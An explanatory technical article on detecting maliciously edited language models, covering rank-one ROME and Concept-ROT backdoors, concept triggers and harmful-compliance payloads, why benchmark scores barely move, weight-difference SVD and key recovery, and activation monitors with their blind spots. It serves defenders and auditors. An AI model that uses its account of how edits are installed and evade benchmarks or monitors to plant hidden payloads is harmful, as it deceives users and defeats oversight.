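# Detecting Maliciously Edited Language Models with Weight Analysis, Concept Probes and Trigger Reconstruction

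## What an edited model is and what an inspector can examine

A large language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, but anyone who has a copy of them can change them afterwards. An edited model is one in which someone has made a model edit, a targeted change made directly to a small set of weights, without ordinary retraining. Researchers developed editing to correct outdated facts, but it can also install a backdoor (also called a trojan), a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The hidden behaviour is called the payload. The inspector's task is to recognise a maliciously edited model before anyone relies on it.

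The problem arises mostly with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can also upload modified versions to repositories such as Hugging Face. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an uploader who claims that extra training on news articles has made a model better at summarising. The claim may well be true, but the model may also contain an edit that tilts its summaries towards a political view. The repository does not verify that the stated training produced the uploaded weights, and the uploader can choose a name close to the original's. A newsroom that wants to keep its material on its own computers might download this model in good faith, and its readers would not know that a model was involved.

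It is unclear how often models are maliciously edited. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors from a large US research programme, run on models from public repositories, found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. The detectors were imperfect, so this is only modest evidence that maliciously edited models are absent. Most publicly known cases are academic demonstrations.

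### Weights, activations and directions

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. The intermediate numbers this produces are called activations. The weights are the same for every prompt, and an inspector can read them straight from the file. Seeing activations, which depend on the prompt, requires running the model on some input. An edit is always present in the weights, but its full effect on the activations appears only when the input contains the trigger.

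Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-ROT*, write the result for one token at layer *l* as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where *h* is the running vector for that token, *a* is the output of attention and *m* is the output of the MLP block. Leaving out a rescaling step, the block computes

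m = W_down · σ(W_up · x)

Here the matrix W_up multiplies the incoming vector *x*, the function σ transforms each entry of the result, and the down-projection matrix W_down then produces a vector that the layer can add to the running vector *h*. W_down comes last in the block, so editing it directly changes what the layer adds to *h*. An attacker could in principle edit other matrices in a similar way, but W_down matters most in what is known about malicious edits.

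Activations also carry information about subject matter. Several lines of research have found that a concept such as sentiment, gender or truthfulness corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space, so prompts that express the concept have activations that point further along that direction. Grimes and colleagues measure how far with a dot product, which they call the concept score. Suppose activations had only two entries and the direction for computer science were (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (3, 4) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A prompt with activations (4, −3) would score zero, although its activation vector is just as long.

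Adding a threshold to this score turns the direction into a simple probe, a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. The separation is rarely perfect. Some prompts are only partly about a subject, and Grimes and colleagues had difficulty finding effective directions in Mistral-7B, one of their three main test models.

### Three ways to install a backdoor

An attacker can poison the training data, fine-tune a finished model or edit its weights directly. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks mainly by who trains the model. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies only tainted examples and the victim trains a model on them, while in model poisoning, the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over the finished model.

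Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of a model's initial training data was enough for three of four attack aims to survive later training for helpfulness and safety. Fine-tuning gives the attacker more control, because he can train an existing model further on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples that pair the trigger with the payload.

A direct edit skips that training run. The attacker calculates a change that ties a chosen input to a chosen output and writes it into the weights. Youssef and colleagues compare the two approaches for the simplest use, changing one fact. Full fine-tuning needs thousands of examples and changes every weight. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method on which Concept-ROT builds, needs a single example and modifies one matrix in one MLP block, at most about 1% of the weights. The edited model runs at the same speed as before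 and has no extra parts. An inspector can easily overlook such a small change, but it is also concentrated in one place.

An attacker could also hide the behaviour in the network's architecture, for example in a malicious activation function. Reese and colleagues exclude this attack because a buyer can compare the network definition with the published design, and any departure from a well-known architecture would need explaining.

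Backdoors also differ in their triggers. A token trigger is a fixed word or string. Early attacks on language models used strings such as "cf", which rarely occur in normal text. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a language model to decide on loans, where an applicant who knows the trigger words always gets a favourable answer. A concept trigger is a subject or idea, which many wordings can express. Grimes and colleagues used concepts such as "computer science" and "ancient civilizations". For the computer science trigger, the payload was to answer harmful questions that the model would otherwise refuse.

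Fendley and colleagues make a similar distinction between "concrete" triggers, which apply a fixed operation to the text, and "meta" triggers, which require the text to meet a more abstract condition. Meta triggers can involve sentence structure and writing style as well as subject matter. Of the 65 papers in their review, 27 involved concepts, although in some of these the concept was in the payload rather than the trigger.

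A concept trigger is harder to search for than a token trigger because there is no single string for an inspector to find and confirm. Its boundary is also vague, since prompts can be more or less about a subject such as computer science. However, ordinary users set off the payload whenever they ask about the subject, without the attacker adding anything to the input, so a tester is more likely to come across it by accident.

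### What the inspector holds

The tools an inspector can use depend on what they have access to. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can examine its weights and run it freely. A customer who uses a model only through a company's interface can send prompts and read answers. An inspector may also have a reference model, a trusted copy of the model from before any suspected change. A reference model is often easy to get if the suspect model is a modified version of a well-known open model and the uploader has named the true original.

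How useful a reference model is depends on how the suspect model was made. Reese and colleagues explain that models trained from scratch start from different random numbers and end with very different weights, so clean and tampered models have no common baseline. Models fine-tuned from the same source stay close to it, and an inspector can check the differences for anything odd. They judge detection significantly easier in this case. When someone directly edits a published model, the original provides the same kind of baseline.

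An inspector could look for data poisoning by searching the training data for suspicious examples, but people who download a model seldom have that data. The data would be little help against a direct edit, because the attacker changes the model after training and the original data can be clean.

Finally, an inspector may suspect a particular payload. For example, a bank may worry about undeserved loan approvals, and a software company may worry about insecure code. Such a suspicion narrows the search considerably, but it can be wrong.

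| Tool | What the inspector needs | What the tool looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original | Suspect weights and a reference model | Where the two sets of weights differ, and in what pattern |
| Weight analysis without the original | Suspect weights, and usually other models known to be clean or tampered with | Statistics that are unusual for a clean model |
| Concept probes | Suspect weights, and prompts whose subject is known | How activations vary with the subject |
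| Trigger reconstruction | Suspect weights, and usually some idea of the payload | An input that sets off the payload |
| Behavioural tests | The ability to send prompts, and a way to recognise the payload | The payload in the model's answers |

### Measuring attacks and detectors

Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Fendley and colleagues score each triggered test input between 0 (failure) and 1 (success) and define the rate as the mean score. Grimes and colleagues counted only exact matches with the target string in one set of experiments but used another model to judge harmful answers, so the two kinds of percentage are not directly comparable. Researchers also report clean performance, which is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants this to stay close to the original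 model's performance, because a drop in quality would draw attention.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of edited models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. Most detectors produce a suspicion score, so both rates depend on the threshold the inspector sets.

A detector might score four edited models 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean models 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches three of the four edited models, a true positive rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all the edited models but raises the false positive rate to 50%.

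The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUC is the area under it. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen edited model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. In the example, the edited model scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so AUC is about 0.81. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUC of 1.0.

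A detector with a respectable AUC can still perform poorly in use. Suppose a repository holds 1,000 models and four carry malicious edits. At the threshold of 0.5, the same detector would find three of the four but also flag 249 of the 996 clean models, so nearly 99% of its alarms would be false. Tests in which half the models are tampered with, as is common in research, do not show this problem. The false positive rate is therefore the first figure to look at for a repository.

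### The TrojAI programme and the untested case

Much of the evidence on detectors comes from TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence), a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. IARPA announced it in February 2019, began work in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and the removal of backdoors. The scenario was a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier and never sees the training data. Research teams submitted automated detectors to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran them offline on models it had withheld from the teams. Over successive rounds, the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, for tasks ranging from image classification to malware detection. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, is dated 23 January 2026.

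The testers first scored detectors by cross entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Teams responded by adjusting and clipping their probabilities, although many of their yes-or-no verdicts were already right. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure. False positives were a major difficulty throughout. A badly trained image classifier that often mistakes one class for another can look much like one with a backdoor.

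Methods generally carried over poorly from one domain to another. Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models, and even when the underlying idea was the same, the teams had to do substantial work to adapt it. This is one reason for caution in applying the programme's results to edited language models. Another is that only 194 of the 19,264 models, about 1%, belonged to the rounds on large language models. The testers built those rounds by fine-tuning, and their text triggers were single words or short phrases. Reese and colleagues warn that abstract concepts as triggers help to make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, but this is an expert judgement and not a measured result, because those rounds contained no such triggers.

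The final report also describes direct weight edits, including Concept-ROT, whose four authors are all on the report's list of test and evaluation staff. In the Concept-ROT paper, Grimes and colleagues suspected that weight analysis might find their edits, but added that other work on editing pointed to ways of making this harder. They also feared that defences designed around fixed triggers might fail against concept triggers, which have no fixed string, and recommended that researchers test existing defences against such edits.

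The two guesses are compatible because they concern different properties of the same edit. Weight analysis depends on the trace the edit leaves in the matrix, while trigger reconstruction depends on what the edit responds to. The trace may be much the same whether the edit responds to a word or a whole subject. One tool could therefore detect an edited model that another misses, and testing this requires examining what an edit writes into the matrix.

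## How a direct weight edit ties a behaviour to a word or a concept

Direct edits rely on viewing the MLP block as a lookup table that takes in a vector and returns whatever it has stored for that vector. An edit adds one entry to the table. This explains why an edited model behaves normally almost everywhere and what shape the change takes in the weights.

### An MLP matrix as a store of keys and values

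The matrix W_down, or W for short, receives a vector k from the earlier part of the block and produces the vector Wk. In the lookup view, k is the key and Wk is the value. (Attention has its own keys and values, which are different quantities.)

The idea goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats each neuron in the block as a memory. A neuron responds to some pattern in the text, and one column of W holds the vector that the neuron contributes when it is active. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also writes the block's output as a sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

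Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced ROME, treated the whole matrix W as the store instead. They assumed that training stores many keys k₁, k₂, … and values v₁, v₂, … in W, so that multiplying W by a key gives roughly the matching value. A key can then be any direction in the input space and need not belong to a single neuron. Later work used this property to build concept triggers.

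To find where a model recalls facts, Meng and colleagues ran the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal, and in the second they added noise to the tokens naming the subject, which usually made the model lose the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored selected activations from the first run, then measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject recovered 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same position. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. An inspector can therefore narrow the search to those layers but not to a single one, because Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of them could hold any given fact.

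The lookup picture has limits. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied edits made with ROME and with MEMIT, its successor for writing many facts at once. A single mask trained over the edited weights reversed more than 70% of the edits in a separate test set. They concluded that an edit suppresses the old fact rather than overwriting it. The editing formula works whether or not the lookup picture is accurate, since, as Grimes and colleagues point out, it can change the behaviour of any linear layer.

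### The ROME update

ROME takes a key k and the value v that the layer should return for it, and changes the matrix as follows:

W_new = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The symbols have these meanings:

- **k** is the key. When the edit changes a fact, k is the input that W receives at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several contexts because the preceding words alter it slightly.
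- **v** is the new value, an output vector that leads the rest of the model to produce the desired answer. Meng and colleagues find it by numerical optimisation before they change any weights.
- **v − Wk** is the gap between the desired output and what the layer returns already.
- **C** is the uncentred covariance of the layer's inputs, which is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. It records how heavily the inputs use each direction. "Uncentred" means that the calculation does not subtract the mean first.
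- **C⁻¹** is the inverse of C. Multiplying by it shrinks the directions that ordinary text uses heavily, relative to the rare ones.
- **ᵀ** turns a column of numbers into a row.

L is a column and (C⁻¹k)ᵀ is a row, so their product is a matrix the same size as W. Every column is a multiple of L, and every row is a multiple of (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The matrix therefore has rank one, which is why the change is called a rank-one edit.

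The denominator of L is the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, which scales the edit so that W_new maps k exactly to v. When W_new multiplies k, the row vector (C⁻¹k)ᵀ times k gives the same number and cancels the denominator, leaving Wk + (v − Wk) = v.

For any other input q, the edit changes the output by L times the scalar (C⁻¹k)ᵀq. The change always points along L, and only its size depends on the input. If q is orthogonal to C⁻¹k, the scalar is zero and the output does not change.

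C determines how much the edit affects other inputs. Suppose the key is (1, 1) and ordinary text uses the second direction much more than the first, so that C is diagonal with entries 1 and 9. Without C in the formula, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each receive half the change intended for the key. With C, the more common input (0, 1) receives a tenth and the rarer input (1, 0) receives nine tenths. The key receives the whole change in both cases.

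Meng and colleagues derive the formula by solving a constrained least-squares problem. They assume that W already minimises the total squared error over all the stored pairs, then find the matrix that minimises the same error while making W_new k equal v exactly. The edit raises the average squared error on the stored pairs by the squared length of v − Wk divided by kᵀC⁻¹k, so the increase is small when the key lies in a direction that ordinary text seldom uses.

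This limits the average damage but does not protect every individual fact. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) describes C as a constraint meant to stop the edited weights from losing unrelated knowledge. Grimes and colleagues repeated the original ROME test on GPT-2 XL with 1,000 edits. The score for leaving other facts unchanged fell from 78.1 before editing to 75.4 afterwards when they estimated C from 100,000 text samples, and to 30.2 when they used only ten.

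### A worked two-by-two edit

Suppose W is the identity matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]], so the layer's output equals its input. Let C also be the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (1, 3).

Before the edit, Wk is (1, 0), so the gap v − Wk is (0, 3). Since C is the identity, C⁻¹k is just k, and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is 1. L is therefore (0, 3). Multiplying the column (0, 3) by the row (1, 0) gives the update

[[0, 0], [3, 0]]

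and the new matrix is [[1, 0], [3, 1]]. It adds three times the first entry of the input to the second entry of the output. If k is the direction for a concept, the first entry of the input is the concept score.

| Concept score | Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) |
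| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

An inspector who has the original matrix can subtract it from the edited one to recover the update. The update's only non-zero singular value (a measure of how far a matrix stretches vectors) is 3. The column (0, 3) is what the edit adds to the output, and the row (1, 0) is the input direction it responds to.

In a real model, the row is a multiple of C⁻¹k, so it does not point exactly along the key. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, show that multiplying the difference by C removes this distortion and recovers the key's direction. They call the result a fingerprint of the edited subject. They were concerned with privacy, because editing a model to erase personal data may reveal whose data it was, but the same fingerprint could help an inspector find a trigger.

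*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) examines another consequence of the rank-one shape, which is that the edit can change how similar the rows of W are to one another. This can happen because the edit adds a multiple of the same row vector to every row. An inspector could measure the similarity between rows without having the original weights.

### From words to concepts

The first edit-based backdoors used words as triggers. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method by Li and colleagues that applies ROME to install triggers made of uncommon tokens. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, BadEdit often reached attack success rates near 100% with a negligible drop in clean performance.

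A search for changes of exactly rank one could miss a malicious edit, because BadEdit writes several key-value pairs. Sun and colleagues show that when MEMIT writes several facts at once, the rank of the change generally equals the number of facts. A better sign is a change whose rank is low compared with the matrix's thousands of rows and columns.

With a word trigger, the key is much the same each time the word appears, so the edit takes effect at close to full strength or hardly at all. A concept has no such fixed key. Grimes and colleagues assume that a layer's input is roughly a sum of parts, k₁ + k₂ + …, each representing some piece of information about the prompt. Because W is linear, its output is the sum Wk₁ + Wk₂ + …, and an edit can target the part that represents the concept without affecting the others. If the input contains the concept part at strength *a*, the layer adds *a*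 times the new value. The table above shows this for strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0. In a real model, the response only approximately matches the concept score, because the edit responds to the direction C⁻¹k.

The payload's appearance is closer to all-or-nothing than proportional to the size of the added vector, because the later layers still have to turn that vector into words. Grimes and colleagues found that prompts with scores near or above the subject's average generally set off the payload.

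The edit's errors occur mostly where the scores of on-concept and off-concept prompts overlap. One test prompt labelled computer science was about social networks in sociology and marketing, and scored low. Another, from the set on schools and colleges, repeatedly mentioned data and scored fairly high for computer science. Chemistry triggers also fired on some physics questions, and pop culture triggers sometimes fired on questions about sculptures and paintings. Grimes and colleagues attribute most of these errors to the concept directions, not the editing formula.

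In some layers, off-concept prompts score below zero, so the edit subtracts the value from their activations. Grimes and colleagues expect the resulting vector to be meaningless, although triggers in such layers often work well. Occasionally, off-concept prompts produce a stronger response than on-concept ones, which makes the layer useless to the attacker. Grimes and colleagues could not tell in advance which concepts and layers would work, so an inspector has no principled way to rule out particular subjects.

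### What Concept-ROT achieved

Concept-ROT, which Grimes and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, installs concept triggers with a single rank-one edit. They tested it on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using eight concepts: ancient civilisations, chemistry, computer science, physics, pop culture and celebrities, schools and universities, sculptures and paintings, and psychology.

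Grimes and colleagues first tested the triggers with a harmless payload, in which the model answers "No." to an ordinary question about the concept and then stops. A language model wrote the questions, including 250 to test each concept. They measured clean performance as the average score on six public benchmarks. They made one set of edits using only prompts about the target concept, and another that also used control prompts about the other concepts.

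The Concept-ROT paper compares its method with four kinds of fine-tuning, each restricted to a single layer: plain fine-tuning; LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights; logit anchoring, which keeps the model's outputs on clean data close to the original model's; and layerwise weight poisoning, an earlier backdoor method. Each cell below gives the attack success rate in percent, followed by the benchmark average, both averaged over the eight concepts.

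| Method | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 / 53.5 | 0 / 69.6 | 0 / 65.7 |
| Concept-ROT, no controls | 94.8 / 53.4 | 87.9 / 69.8 | 76.4 / 65.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning, no controls | 90.3 / 33.3 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 78.2 / 64.4 |
| LoRA, no controls | 80.7 / 35.4 | 73.9 / 56.9 | 84.3 / 36.2 |
| Concept-ROT, with controls | 89.7 / 53.2 | 88.7 / 68.4 | 91.1 / 62.7 |
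| Plain fine-tuning, with controls | 89.1 / 38.0 | 88.7 / 63.2 | 84.7 / 65.0 |
| LoRA, with controls | 73.3 / 39.6 | 89.1 / 66.3 | 84.5 / 46.0 |
| Logit anchoring, with controls | 93.6 / 52.8 | 92.4 / 69.5 | 38.1 / 65.4 |
| Layerwise weight poisoning, with controls | 99.2 / 30.9 | 96.3 / 43.3 | 97.3 / 31.2 |

Concept-ROT's success rates ranged from 76% to 95%, and its benchmark averages stayed within about 3 points of the unedited model's. Fine-tuning often lowered benchmark scores more visibly. Without control prompts, plain fine-tuning lowered Gemma's average by about 20 points, which anyone comparing the model with its published scores would notice. Layerwise weight poisoning had the highest success rates but lowered benchmark scores the most.

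Fine-tuning was sometimes harder to spot. Logit anchoring lost less than a point on every model, and on Gemma and Llama it triggered about as reliably as Concept-ROT, or more so. But logit anchoring, layerwise weight poisoning and plain fine-tuning all often set off the payload on questions about other subjects, while Concept-ROT's false positive rates on such questions were consistently low.

The LoRA additions in this comparison also had rank one. An inspector who finds a rank-one difference in a single layer therefore cannot tell from this alone whether someone calculated it directly or produced it through a very narrow fine-tuning run, which may be harmless.

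In a separate experiment, Grimes and colleagues used the word "tartan" to trigger a more serious payload, answering harmful questions. The edited Llama model answered 93.1% of the harmful test questions with the trigger and 13.8% without it, the same share as before the edit. The Llama model that was fine-tuned instead answered 97.5% even without the trigger, so a routine safety test would have exposed it. Across five models, the edit's success rate with the trigger ranged from 62.3% to 93.1%, and it fell only slightly after further safety training.

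The final experiment combined the computer science trigger with the harmful payload on Gemma-7B. The model became much more likely to answer harmful questions with high concept scores, but mostly not those on other subjects, although there was some noise. This combination is the most worrying use of the method, but the evidence is weaker than in the eight-concept experiment because it covers one concept and one model.

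### Why benchmark scores barely move

The edit barely changes the layer's output for most benchmark questions, partly because its formula makes it respond to a single input direction.

Averaging benchmark scores hides much of the remaining effect. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly in every subject, and an edit makes it fail every question in one of them. If that subject accounts for 1% of the benchmark, the overall score falls by 0.7 points. Differences this small are hard to interpret. Llama's average rose by 0.2 points after one set of Concept-ROT edits, which doesn't show that the backdoor improved the model.

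Whether an edit changes benchmark scores also depends on its payload. The benchmarks that Grimes and colleagues used mainly test knowledge and reasoning, with questions on school science, common sense and arithmetic. They do not test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so an edit that makes the model answer such requests could work perfectly without changing any benchmark answer. For the "tartan" backdoor, the average benchmark score changed by between 0.00% and 0.22% across the five models.

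Other malicious edits also left benchmark scores almost unchanged. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives four benchmark scores for Llama3-8B-Instruct before and after such edits. The largest change was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score fell from 62.2 to about 61.2. The other three scores moved by 0.2 points or less.

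An inspector may learn more from a benchmark's separate scores than from their average, especially if one section covers the suspected subject. Even then, a drop in a score would reveal only payloads that make answers worse, so a normal benchmark result is weak evidence that a model is free of edits.

### Traces in the running model

Some traces of an edit appear in the activations, and these may help detect it where benchmark scores do not. Holmov and colleagues found that their mask, which reversed many edits, removed excessive attention in later layers. The edited MLP block apparently depends on those layers attending too strongly to its output, since applying the mask during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%. Their edits changed single facts, and an edit that responds to a whole subject may behave differently.

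In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) report internal features shared by a range of backdoor behaviours, whether the attacker had used fine-tuning or weight editing. They studied Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Suppressing these features lowered the attack success rate, and amplifying them produced the target behaviour on clean prompts. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation that the features contribute to the behaviour.

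A shared feature would be particularly useful against concept triggers, since an inspector could look for it without guessing which subject triggers the backdoor. But if the feature is active only when the backdoor is triggered, the inspector still has to run the model on a prompt about that subject.

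## Comparing the weights with a trusted original

An inspector who has a reference model can look for an edit without guessing which subject sets it off. The comparison begins with subtraction. For every matrix in the suspect model, the inspector subtracts the matching matrix of the reference model:

D = W_suspect − W_reference

D is zero wherever the weights are unchanged. After a single ROME edit with no further training, only one matrix has a nonzero D. In Llama-3.1-8B, that matrix would have 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 59 million of the model's 8 billion weights, and its D would have rank one.

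This is true whether the trigger is a word or a concept, because Concept-ROT puts its key into the same formula. An edit triggered by a concept therefore leaves as simple a trace as one triggered by a single rare word, even though people can phrase the concept in thousands of ways.

In real files, D has only approximately rank one, because developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers and rounding adds tiny errors to the edited matrix. If the uploader saved the model in a different number format, small differences also appear throughout the weights. The inspector therefore looks for one component that is much larger than the rest.

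Such a component shows that someone made a narrow change, but the change may only correct an outdated fact. Even then, the component would contradict an uploader's claim to have trained the whole model on news articles. The inspector has to decompose D to learn what the edit responds to.

### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

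D = σ₁u₁r₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each r is an input direction and each u is an output direction. All have length one, and the directions within each set are perpendicular to one another. Each singular value σ gives the size of its piece, so an input of length one along r₁ produces an output of length σ₁ along u₁. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values.

The update from the two-by-two example, [[0, 0], [3, 0]], has a single piece, with σ₁ = 3, u₁ = (0, 1) and r₁ = (1, 0), because its second singular value is zero. Reversing both u₁ and r₁ gives the same matrix, so the choice of sign is arbitrary.

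The W_down matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 singular values. After a bare edit, D has one large singular value, and the other 4,095 are zero apart from rounding. The output direction u₁ points along L, and the input direction r₁ points along C⁻¹k.

Multiplying D by C recovers the key. Since C is symmetric, it cancels its own inverse:

DC = L(C⁻¹k)ᵀC = Lkᵀ

The input direction of DC is therefore the key itself, up to length and sign. In the earlier example with C = diag(1, 9) and the key (1, 1), the row of D points along (1, 1/9), which looks like a response to the first entry alone. Multiplying it by C gives (1, 1) again.

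An inspector can estimate C without the attacker's help by running ordinary text through the reference model. Sun and colleagues used 100,000 Wikipedia samples by default, but found that 100 samples worked about as well against MEMIT, and that using text from other collections made little difference.

### Identifying the edited subject

A recovered key is a list of 14,336 numbers that a person can't interpret, so Sun and colleagues test candidate names to find which name it represents. They insert each candidate into a generic sentence such as "The mother tongue of … is …", run the reference model and record the vector that enters the edited matrix at the name's last token. For a single edit, the score is the absolute cosine similarity between this vector and the recovered key, which is 1 when the two lie along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. For a batch of edits, the score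 measures how much of the candidate's vector lies in the space that the recovered directions span.

The generic sentence works because the vector depends mostly on the name. Sun and colleagues found that the vector stayed very similar when they put the same person's name in ten different sentences, so the inspector does not need to know the attacker's wording.

They tested the method on GPT-J, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using two standard collections of facts. For single ROME edits, it ranked the right name first among roughly 2,000 candidates every time, though they tested only 30 edits, five for each model and collection. For batches of 10, 50 or 100 edits made with MEMIT or the later AlphaEdit, it recovered between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects on average. Enlarging the pool to 10 million names lowered this by no more than 3%.

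For a single edit, access to the weights made little difference. Sun and colleagues also ranked candidates by how much the two models' outputs differed, and this simpler method missed only one of the 30 edits. With 100 edits at once, the output-based method found as few as 43% of the subjects on average in some tests, while the weight-based method still found at least 94%.

The inspector must also account for the editing method. AlphaEdit removes part of each key, so Sun and colleagues apply the same removal to the candidates before comparing them. In their tests, they assumed that the inspector knew the method. An inspector who does not know it could try several, but this risks more chance matches.

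In a second stage, Sun and colleagues search for the sentence that the edit targeted. Editing makes a model give one answer a very high probability, so they look for the sentence template where uncertainty about the next token has fallen most. After single ROME edits on one of the collections, the right template always ranked in the top 20 of 1,000 candidates, but it ranked first in only 20% to 60% of runs. This stage may work poorly for a payload such as answering harmful questions, which has no single next token.

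Sun and colleagues suggest that auditors could use their method to check that an update makes only the claimed corrections and does not install a backdoor. But they tested only edits to facts about named subjects, not backdoors or concept keys. The algebra is the same for a concept, so recovery of the direction should work just as well after a bare edit. The experiments do not show whether anyone can recognise the subject from that direction.

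### Monitoring the directions that changed

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight difference without a list of candidates. For each layer of a fine-tuned model, they decompose the differences in W_down and the attention output matrix. They keep the 20 largest output directions from each matrix, 40 per layer, and monitor how strongly the model's activations align with them as it runs.

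The method first runs ordinary chats through the model and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity for each direction. A later prompt raises an alarm if any of its tokens falls outside a recorded range. If ordinary prompts all come from the same distribution, the false positive rate after n − 1 prompts is at most about 2t/n, where t is the number of directions, because each of the n prompts has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value for a direction and a 1/n chance of giving the lowest. For 1,000 directions and 100,000 prompts, the bound is 2%.

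The table below gives the results for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Zhong and Raghunathan counted alarms both before the model began its answer and after it finished. The false positive rates are for ordinary chats. "Low-rank" means LoRA fine-tuning, and "poisoned feedback" means the attacker tampered with the human ratings used to train the model.

| Training method | Trigger | Alarm before the answer | Alarm by the end | False positive rate |
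|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| Low-rank | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| Low-rank | Any of three words | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Low-rank | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| Low-rank | "Discussing OpenAI" | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
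| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned feedback | One string | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the low-rank model with three alternative trigger words. They suspect the monitor missed many of that model's triggers because two of the words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary chats. When they trained a similar model with rarer words, alarms before the answer rose from 27% to 53%. Alarms by the end rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words can explain only part of the failure.

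Detection also depended on the quality of the backdoor training. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on poor data, often gave incoherent answers, and the monitor caught on average 56% of triggered completions for one type of trigger and 73% for another. After the models were retrained on better data, it caught 100% and 93%.

These false positive rates are the share of clean prompts that the monitor wrongly flags. At a rate of 0.5%, a service that handles 100,000 prompts a day would get 500 false alarms a day. Zhong and Raghunathan did not measure the share of clean models in a repository that an inspector would wrongly reject.

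Comparing the two models' activations directly worked less well. As a baseline, Zhong and Raghunathan ran each prompt through both models and measured the total distance between their activations in a middle layer. On the five models with poisoned feedback, this caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, because ordinary safety training had also changed the activations. The SVD directions let the monitor separate the effects of poisoning from those of safety training.

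### The monitor and concept triggers

All the backdoors in that table come from training, not direct edits, and have fixed strings as triggers. One string, "Discussing OpenAI", names a topic, but the trigger is the phrase itself.

The test that came closest to looking for a concept used "unlearned" models, which their developers had trained to lose knowledge of a subject or to stop producing harmful content. The monitor flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of completions on harmful requests in another. In a third, which had lost hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, it flagged only 36%. Comparing weights can therefore reveal the broad subject of a change, but not reliably.

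Zhong and Raghunathan also removed the unlearned subject from the ordinary chats before recording the normal ranges. An inspector who does not know the subject cannot do this. If the trigger were computer science, ordinary chats would contain many questions about it. The recorded ranges would then include the backdoor's effect, and the monitor would not flag the backdoor when it was triggered.

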